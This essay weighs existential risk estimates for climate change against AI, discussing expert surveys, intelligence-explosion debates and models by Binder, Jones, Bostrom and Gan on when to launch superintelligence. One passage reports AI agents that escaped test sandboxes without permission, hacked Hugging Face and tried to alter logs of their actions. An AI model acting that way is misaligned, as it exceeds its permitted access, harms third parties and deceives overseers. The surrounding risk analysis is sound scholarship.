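John Halstead, who wrote a book-length review of the question in 2022, was even more optimistic. He could not get his estimate of the direct extinction risk from climate change above about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get his estimate of the indirect risk, for example through a war between great powers, above 1 in 1,000.

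Luke Kemp and colleagues objected in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had hardly studied the worst cases of climate change. They noted that with high emissions and fast population growth, about 2 billion people could be living in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with about 30 million when they wrote. The affected areas would include seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and parts of two nuclear-armed states.

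Kemp and colleagues did not estimate the probability of extinction. They wanted research into how famine, disease and conflict might trigger one another, which studies of a single kind of damage would miss. That is a good reason to distrust a figure as low as 1 in 100,000, but a shortage of research doesn't show that the true figure is high.

War is the most discussed indirect route. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts on climate and conflict how much warming would affect armed conflict within countries. On average, the experts saw a 13 per cent chance of a substantial increase in the risk of such conflict at 2 °C of warming and a 26 per cent chance at 4 °C. They thought poverty and weak government had mattered much more so far. A civil war is also far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

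Small indirect effects of climate change could still add up. Ord put the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6. If warming made countries more hostile and raised that total by a hundredth, it would add about 1 in 600, more than his whole estimate for climate change. Since AI makes up most of Ord's total, much of the added risk would probably come from hostile countries rushing to build it.

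### Estimates for AI

Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years, a hundred times his estimate for climate change. That was one person's judgment, but larger groups have also answered similar questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, ran a tournament in 2022. As Hadshar explains, the entrants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They made forecasts and then tried to change one another's minds. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, to find out why. It also runs a regular panel called LEAP, which began in 2025 with 339 experts. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

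| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament entrants, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts about 3%, superforecasters about 0.4% |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% (10% for one wording) |
| 22 people who disagreed, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptical group 0.12% |
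| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | An AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | The same as LEAP | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 5 per cent figure is not an estimate of existential risk, because people could recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, though it would be the worst in history. AI could also take control from people permanently without killing a tenth of them, which the LEAP question would not count.

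LEAP's experts also gave a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100. Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough figure, but the experts seem to attribute about half of the risk to AI. The other half would cover climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and everything else.

Individual researchers at AI companies have given much higher figures. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10 per cent "within the next decade". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

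*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some even higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

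### Why the numbers are weak evidence

An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from data on millions of houses, but there is no such data for human extinction or superintelligence because neither has happened. Forecasters also can't build a record of correctly predicting extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction.

Small changes in wording also affect estimates. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and his colleagues asked members of the public to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages typically said about 2 per cent, while those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of rare events, typically said about 1 in 30 million. Specialists are presumably less affected, but few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million.

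Risk estimates often change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that percentages make guesses sound scientific. She quotes Hubinger's figure for the next decade but soon afterwards describes it as a forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that Dario Amodei put the chance of human extinction at 25 per cent. In September 2025, he said there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which might not mean extinction.

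Survey results also depend on who answers. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to take a job in AI safety, so a survey of safety researchers will produce high numbers. AI Impacts tried to avoid this by inviting authors from across the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the way the AI Impacts survey framed the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four different wordings produced similar answers, and that 95 per cent of the people who started the survey finished it. The high completion rate makes bias from people dropping out less of a concern, but it doesn't show whether the many people who never started would have answered differently.

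O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were all more common answers. This corrects the idea that the whole field is terrified, but it doesn't contradict the 5 per cent median, because a researcher could see a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry most about fake news, which is already a problem.

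O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey in mid-2024, and only 7.6 per cent of the people they invited responded. Opinion may have shifted since then. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

### Why experts and forecasters disagree

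The sceptics in the 22-person study were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned group were all experts on AI or related risks. After the two groups spent eight weeks reading and arguing, their risk estimates still differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Predictions of doom have nearly always been wrong, and most new technologies spread more slowly than their inventors expect, so this method gives a low estimate of the risk from AI. Experts are more likely to think about the mechanism, such as what a system far cleverer than people might do if its goals differed from theirs. Past frequencies are a poor guide to something without precedent, and a vivid mechanism can seem more likely than it is.

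Superforecasters' record on AI is not very good. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI won gold in July 2025. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts that year, it found no clear link between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk, so the results so far don't show which group to trust about extinction.

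The two groups have since moved closer on how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found few differences between them, although experts tended to expect more progress where the two disagreed. They now seem divided over how much harm that progress will do.

AI models could in principle settle such arguments, since they now predict ordinary events about as well as the best people. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to less ordinary questions. The models' estimates also differ, ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2050.

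All this makes it unwise to base policy on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. But it doesn't make the risk negligible, because not knowing how large a danger is gives us no reason to think it is small.

### The case that climate is the real existential threat

Anandi Hattiangadi, Devdatt Dubhashi and four other researchers take the opposite view in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026). They argue that any rational estimate of the chance of AI doom should be "minuscule". They write that climate change is itself an existential risk and that the race to build AI could make it worse.

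Hattiangadi and colleagues begin their case against AI doom with the fact that nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning general AI at least as capable as people. If anyone knew, they would already have built it. Companies are therefore counting on AI systems to work it out for themselves, but Hattiangadi and colleagues see no evidence that this is even remotely likely.

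Hattiangadi and colleagues are replying to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. Chan and colleagues write that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028, and that people should take full automation of AI research within a few years seriously. Hattiangadi and colleagues overstate this when they describe the paper as predicting full automation by 2028.

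Those who expect an intelligence explosion do have evidence that AI research is being automated. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Whether such automation would lead to an explosion depends partly on r, the returns to research effort. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces still better software, but new ideas also get harder to find. If r is above 1, each improvement takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the gains from better software and progress fades.

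Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed that high and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

Other obstacles may well get in the way of an intelligence explosion. A shortage of chips could prevent one if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Training runs can take three months or more, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes AI that helps with research from AI that can keep improving itself with little human direction. So far, companies have demonstrated only the first.

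Hattiangadi and colleagues are therefore right that an intelligence explosion is uncertain, but that doesn't make its probability minuscule. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks self-improving AI now looks plausible, and that people lack even a clear framework for working out what it would lead to. Recent progress also casts doubt on the claim that people can't build something cleverer than themselves without a full plan. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems, working on their own, have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that most LEAP experts expect AGI this century, with a median date of 2050.

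Even someone who doubts those experts would find a very low estimate of AI risk hard to defend. Suppose superintelligence has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity if it does. The risk is then 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure for climate change. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent is also close to that figure. Climate change would clearly be the greater existential risk only if AI were safer than most sceptics think, or if climate change were more dangerous than Ord and Halstead think.

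The two sides also disagree about an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete separately on isolated computers. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. Chan and colleagues see this as an early example of AI escaping its limits.

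Hattiangadi and colleagues object that the agents had no intentions and didn't "go rogue". OpenAI had trained them to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. This is a fair account of who was to blame, but the danger doesn't depend on whether an AI system has intentions like a person's. Alignment is supposed to prevent a system from doing harm while carrying out its task in a way nobody wanted. Still, one hacking incident doesn't show that a more capable system would kill everyone.

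Their climate argument is strongest on ordinary harm. They cite a forecast that AI will use 3 per cent of the world's energy by 2030 and fear that this could hasten a catastrophic tipping point. AI's energy use could do so, but only slightly. If data centres emitted 330 million tonnes of CO2 a year, ten years of their emissions would equal about four weeks of the world's current total. A threshold the world would otherwise reach in ten years would arrive about a month early. AI's effects on oil production and economic growth could be larger, but they are much less certain.

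Hattiangadi and colleagues also hold the argument that AI is an existential risk to a higher standard than the same argument about warming. They fault Chan and colleagues for having no precise roadmap to AGI, but nobody has a precise account of how 2.8 °C of warming would end humanity either.

Another reason to spend money on AI safety doesn't depend on which risk is larger. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, points out that climate change already has the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. AI has far less, so an extra million dollars might achieve more there.

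### AI as a slow-moving risk

AI could also do its damage gradually, rather than through the sudden disaster that most of these estimates bring to mind. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a superintelligence seizing control, from accumulative ones. In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption each weaken society a little, until it is so fragile that a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

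Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, that reason weakens. A government might then neglect its citizens, much as some states do when they can live off oil revenue. Citizens could still object, but they would have less to bargain with. Chan and colleagues raise the related worry that automating the work of the state would let a leader seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

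AI could cause collective harm even if every system does what it is told. Each company could replace its staff with AI for sensible reasons and do very little harm on its own, just as each driver does by burning a tank of petrol. The combined result could still be bad for everyone, and no single company could prevent it by being careful.

This complicates the division between state and step risks. If Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues are right, some of the danger from AI keeps adding up while people use it, even if they built it safely, just as the danger from warming adds up while they burn coal. The danger from AI may also be harder to track, because scientists can count tonnes of CO2 and estimate the warming from each, but they have no agreed measure of how much influence ordinary people have lost.

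Some people who doubt that AI will cause a sudden catastrophe find a slow one more believable. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 22 participants about the next thousand years, and included severe harm to human wellbeing as well as extinction, the sceptics' median estimate rose to about 30 per cent. The concerned group's median was about 40 per cent, so much of the two groups' disagreement about this century was about how quickly the harm would happen.

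### Thorstad's objection

It seems obvious that the higher an existential risk is, the more important it is to reduce it. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a paper that Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*. His starting point is a simple model in which humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century, and every century is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries still to come is then:

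expected centuries = (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect 4 more centuries, compared with 49 if the risk is 2 per cent. If people halve the risk for this century alone, those totals rise to 4.5 and 49.5, a gain of half a century in both cases. People in the riskier world avoid a larger danger now, but they are more likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel.

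Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6 and the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000. If the total risk were 1 in 6 in every century, eliminating this century's risk from climate change would be worth about seven months of human existence, while cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point would be worth about six years. AI would still be the greater existential risk, but neither benefit would be astronomical. If ordinary climate damage made this century 2 per cent worse, the loss would be equivalent to two years of human existence, more than three times the expected loss from the small chance that climate change ends humanity.

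Ord doesn't expect the risk to stay that high. He thinks humanity is passing through a dangerous period and that the risk will fall greatly if people survive it. If it fell to 0.1 per cent per century, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more centuries after surviving this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then be worth about ten centuries instead of six years. Thorstad accepts that such a fall would make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly important, but he finds the usual arguments for expecting it unconvincing. For example, greater wisdom might not lower the risk enough, and settling other planets wouldn't protect people from hostile AI.

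Several readers of Harris's summary replied that he had left out the best argument, which is that safe, advanced AI could protect humanity from most other dangers. Thorstad mentions this argument only in a footnote, as too large a subject for the paper. One reader, Wei Dai, also doubted that a technologically mature civilisation would keep facing a 10 per cent risk every century, since it could build defences against the dangers it knew about. Another replied that it was wishful thinking to expect AI to remove nearly all risk permanently. If AI permanently halved a risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected future would grow only from 4 centuries to 9.

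Anyone who thinks AI is very dangerous, and who justifies safety work by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, also has to assume that if humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, the centuries after it will be much safer than this one.

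## How long to wait: models that weigh delay against danger

Safety work takes time, and slow-moving risks keep growing while developers do it. By the earlier calculation, a ten-year delay to an invention that would eliminate a tenth of the world's CO2 emissions would add about 0.02 °C of warming. In a more extreme case, if advanced AI would end all CO2 emissions, about 40 billion tonnes a year, the same delay would add about 0.18 °C, or between 0.11 and 0.25 °C on the IPCC's likely range. No invention could replace every power station and car overnight, so 0.18 °C is close to the most warming that a ten-year delay could add through CO2.

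That is a serious amount of warming, but it builds up evenly, at about 0.0015 °C per month of delay. No single month matters much unless the extra warming pushes something past a tipping point. Models of how long to wait compare the harm from delay with the danger from AI in a common unit.

### A basic model of when to launch

The simplest way to compare launch dates is by the chance that humanity survives. Binder proposed a model of this kind in 2021, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists it among the forerunners of its own. In Binder's model, humanity faces a background danger from everything except superintelligence, with a constant hazard rate, h. A superintelligence launched (put into wide use) today would destroy humanity with probability p0. Safety work reduces that risk by a steady fraction, s, each year. A successful launch ends the background danger for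 good.

If people wait T years and then launch, they have to survive both the wait and the launch:

survival = e^(−hT) × (1 − p0·e^(−sT))

The first part is the chance of getting through T years of background danger, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting one more year lowers the first part by a fraction h. It also lowers the AI risk at that point, p, by s × p, which raises the chance of a good launch by a fraction s × p ÷ (1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is bigger than the loss. The two are equal when

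AI risk at launch = h ÷ (h + s)

so the best time to launch is when safety work has brought the risk down to that level. The wait is then:

T = (1 ÷ s) × ln(p0 × (h + s) ÷ h)

The table uses Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for the initial AI risk and assumes that safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The 5 per cent is a guess, because nobody has measured it. The first two background dangers are also Ord's estimates, spread evenly over a century. The third is the average chance of dying in a given year for people who have 40 years left to live, so "survival" in that row means a typical person's survival rather than the species'.

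| Danger that a successful launch would end | Chance per year | AI risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, as an existential risk | 0.001% | 0.02% | About 124 years |
| All existential risks except AI | 0.07% | 1.4% | About 40 years |
| Ordinary death | 2.5% | 33% | None |

With all non-AI existential risks included, launching today would give humanity a 90 per cent chance of survival, and waiting 40 years would raise it to 96 per cent.

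Climate change has almost no effect on this result. Removing it from the existential risks in the second row would lengthen the best wait by about three months. The argument for building superintelligence soon to reduce existential risk must therefore depend mainly on other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

The waits are sensitive to the guess about how fast safety work reduces risk. If it removed 20 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the first two waits would fall to 38 and 17 years. At 1 per cent a year, they would be about 460 and 42 years. The second wait hardly changes between 1 and 5 per cent because slower safety work takes more years to reduce the risk, but each year of waiting also achieves less.

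The background danger matters just as much. If the other numbers in the table stay the same, a danger of about 0.6 per cent a year would be enough to justify launching at once. The danger could plausibly rise that high if AI systems short of superintelligence made it easy to design new diseases. Waiting would then be the riskier choice, provided a superintelligence could remove the danger.

That proviso is one of several assumptions in the model. The model also assumes that success ends every background danger, which would be false if AI slowly took power away from ordinary people even after a safe launch. It assumes that safety work continues at the same rate for decades, whether or not researchers have advanced systems to study. It counts only survival, so a century of floods, heatwaves and crop failures makes no difference to its results unless it ends humanity. Someone on the coast of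 Bangladesh would find the waits of 40 and 124 years much less attractive.

In the model, the background danger never falls to zero, so humanity is certain to die out eventually if it never launches advanced AI. The model therefore can't support a permanent halt, however dangerous AI is. A model could support one only if it allowed people to reduce the other dangers fast enough without AI.

Finally, the model has a single decision-maker who cares about everyone. A government that thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would, by the same formula, accept an AI risk of up to 17 per cent. It would launch today, 40 years before the best date for humanity as a whole.

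### Growth, risk and the speed of progress

In Binder's model the background danger stays the same until the launch, but in reality technology changes it. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, have studied what this means for the speed of economic growth. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that they use a distinction close to Bostrom's between state and step risks.

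Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology in which the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent. If the stage lasts 20 years, the total risk is about 4 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts ten years and the total risk is about 2 per cent. If the risk comes from each new step in the technology instead of each year, speed makes no difference, because people have to take the same steps either way. On this simple accounting, faster progress never increases the total risk and may reduce it.

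A second argument for speed concerns wealth. Bostrom summarises an earlier paper in which Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build terrible weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period, even if it raised the danger for a while.

Both arguments weaken if safety depends on how much time passes rather than on wealth. An alignment researcher may need three years to understand a new kind of system, and doubling everyone's income wouldn't halve that time. In that case, taking the same step sooner makes it more dangerous. The first argument also holds only if the dangerous stage ends. If each stage leads to a worse one, going faster only means reaching the worse ones sooner.

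### How much risk is extra income worth?

Most people would accept a tiny risk of death for a large enough pay rise. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. Jones starts with an AI that makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year people use it.

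He takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If running the AI for another year carries a 1 per cent risk, the expected loss is therefore worth 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so people should use it. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent and they should never switch it on, so a small disagreement about the risk can reverse the decision.

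As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to another rise in income. At a risk of 1 per cent, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which here means how fast extra money loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

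With a risk aversion of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would have a one-in-three chance of dying, but would end up 55 times richer if they survived. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a 4 per cent risk of dying.

Jones also calculates the largest risk worth taking if all the danger comes when people switch the AI on. In the middle column of figures, AI also halves the death rate from other causes, so life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. In the last column, income becomes infinite immediately.

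| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income, death rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very nearly) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. Economists mostly use values of 1 or more, and Jones finds the results at 1 and below unappealing. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra money does. Jones describes it as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern how likely people are to be alive.

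We can also use Jones's method to value AI's benefits for the climate. Suppose, generously, that AI prevented enough climate damage to make everyone 5 per cent better off permanently. With a year of life worth six years' consumption, that would justify an extinction risk of about 0.8 per cent (5 ÷ 6). Justifying a larger risk would take other benefits, which in his model come from medicine.

If AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to future generations pushes the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero, because extinction destroys so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in one version of the model, because every later generation lives longer too and the population grows faster as a result. Jones gives a simpler example in which the number of births is fixed and AI doubles the length of every life from now on. Someone who adds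 up all future wellbeing would then accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

This result depends on there never being another way to lengthen lives. If ordinary medicine could do the same within two hundred years, the gamble would risk the entire future to get longer lives at most two hundred years sooner. Jones acknowledges that his model also leaves out safety research, which could make it better to delay, and that it treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

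### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the medical argument much further. In 2003 he calculated that a small cut in existential risk was worth a delay of millions of years. In the new paper he adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

He compares humanity, in deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because the player could put the gun down and live.

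People alive now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence could restore everyone to the health of a 20-year-old and keep them there. At the death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, people would live for about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives a longer life on average whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

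which is true for any x below 97 per cent. The very high figure follows directly from the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence could add only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure doesn't determine when to launch, because people could also launch later. Bostrom's next model works like Binder's, but uses the death rate of individuals instead of existential risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times in the table, which depend on how dangerous a launch would be today and how much of that danger safety work removes each year.

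| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

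The waits are longest when the risk is high and safety work is fairly slow, because fast work would soon be finished and most people would die before very slow work made much difference.

The table leaves out the danger that remains at the end of the wait. By Bostrom's formula, if safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at 69 per cent.

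Bostrom then adds some more realistic preferences. Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent and safety work removes 1 per cent of it a year. The best choice in the table for this case is to launch now. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, a distant extra millennium loses most of its appeal and the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. If they also moderately dislike gambling with their lives, the best wait is about four years, and the remaining risk at launch is still 48 per cent.

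### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady pace. Researchers can learn only so much about a superintelligence before one exists, but once they have a nearly finished system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

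In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about the first four months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. An initial risk of 20 per cent would fall to a little over 10 per cent in the first 1.3 years. Another five years would reduce it only to about 8 per cent, and about an eighth of the people alive at the start of that period would die of other causes during it. The best pause in this scenario is therefore 1.3 years.

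If people could also choose how quickly to reach that point, hurrying would often be best, because the most productive safety work comes afterwards. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that developers should decide when to launch based on tests rather than a date fixed in advance, launching sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Suppose safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 48 per cent, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13 per cent. People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so Bostrom argues that a society that prioritises its worst-off members should launch sooner.

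If doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting for it, and it might be best to wait several decades. Specialised medical AI that helped them do this would also allow more time for safety work on more dangerous systems.

On a person-affecting view, the reason to hurry is almost entirely ageing and disease, and climate change again adds very little. Bressler's estimates of extra deaths from heat and cold by 2100, quoted earlier, average between about 100,000 and 1 million a year, while about 62 million people die each year from all causes.

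### Replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI, was appalled by Bostrom's analysis. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects most to counting only people alive today, and doesn't accept that calling this an assumption excuses it. He argues that researchers choose what to study first, and that the analysis that includes future generations may arrive too late to matter.

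The model leaves out other things that most people alive today care about, including their grandchildren and humanity having a future. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but mainly for people who already exist. He thinks young people's wish to help the old and old people's wish to help the young roughly cancel out.

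Häggström would also require consent, at least from a solid majority of the world's population, before anyone launched a superintelligence. The surgery comparison strengthens this objection, because surgeons are supposed to get the patient's consent before operating. A supporter of Bostrom could answer that nobody asks dying people whether they consent to a delay, but that is a reason to ask everyone about both launching and waiting, and it hardly supports leaving the decision to a company.

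Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of people who die. His arithmetic then gives the same value to two different cases. In one, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. In the other, 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, certainly die, and the remaining 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second monstrous, yet the first is worse if the future matters at all, because the second leaves survivors to carry on. Bostrom replies that the 97 per cent figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also warns in the paper that his models do not support any particular policy on their own. Häggström fears that politicians and company leaders will use the paper as if they did.

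Even a little concern for future generations can change the results. Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent and safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's formula puts the best time to launch about 9 years from now, when the risk would be 32 per cent. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16 per cent.

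The answer changes far more if only humanity's survival counts. With a risk of 20 per cent today and safety work that removes 10 per cent of it a year, Bostrom's person-affecting model gives a wait of eight months. Binder's model, with the same numbers and a background danger of 0.07 per cent a year, gives 32 years. The two models make the same assumptions about AI and safety work and differ only in whose survival counts, which no further evidence about AI can settle.

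Most people's moral views probably lie somewhere in between, and so would the best wait. A ten-year wait would seem far too long to someone with terminal cancer but recklessly short to someone thinking about the next thousand generations. It would add at most about 0.18 °C of warming.

### Promising both safety and speed

In all of these models, someone knows how quickly safety work reduces the danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a government can promise without knowing this. The government wants to guarantee a risk ceiling, or a limit on the chance of catastrophe in any month. It also wants to guarantee a deadline, so that its leading company never falls so far behind schedule that a foreign rival can overtake it.

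The numbers come mostly from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. They describe the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the government can allow 30 months in total.

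Without any safety work, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research were half as productive as assumed, the job would take 34 months, and the government could not keep both promises under any plan. It can honestly make them only if it is sure that safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed.

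That minimum leaves no computing power for building the final system, so a workable plan needs a bit more. Gan plans to spend the first year entirely on safety research, then carry out the original 18 months of development unchanged. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the company has four times as much. Development then takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed.

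At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent instead of 75. In exchange, customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of what the services would have been worth to them over five years. Any climate scientists who rely on the company's general AI would be among those customers. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the plan of this kind that loses the least value needs only seven and a half months of learning and loses about 4 per cent.

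Gan also disagrees with Bostrom about when to pause. A month of waiting is worth:

safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of standing still

A month's pause does the most good at the start of the period, because nearly all the danger still lies ahead and the current system is fairly safe. By about month 16, the same pause does more harm than good, because the system people already have is so dangerous. In the basic scenario, a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent.

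Bostrom's late pause does better only if both stronger systems make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is about month nine. Even then the benefit is small, with a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 30.

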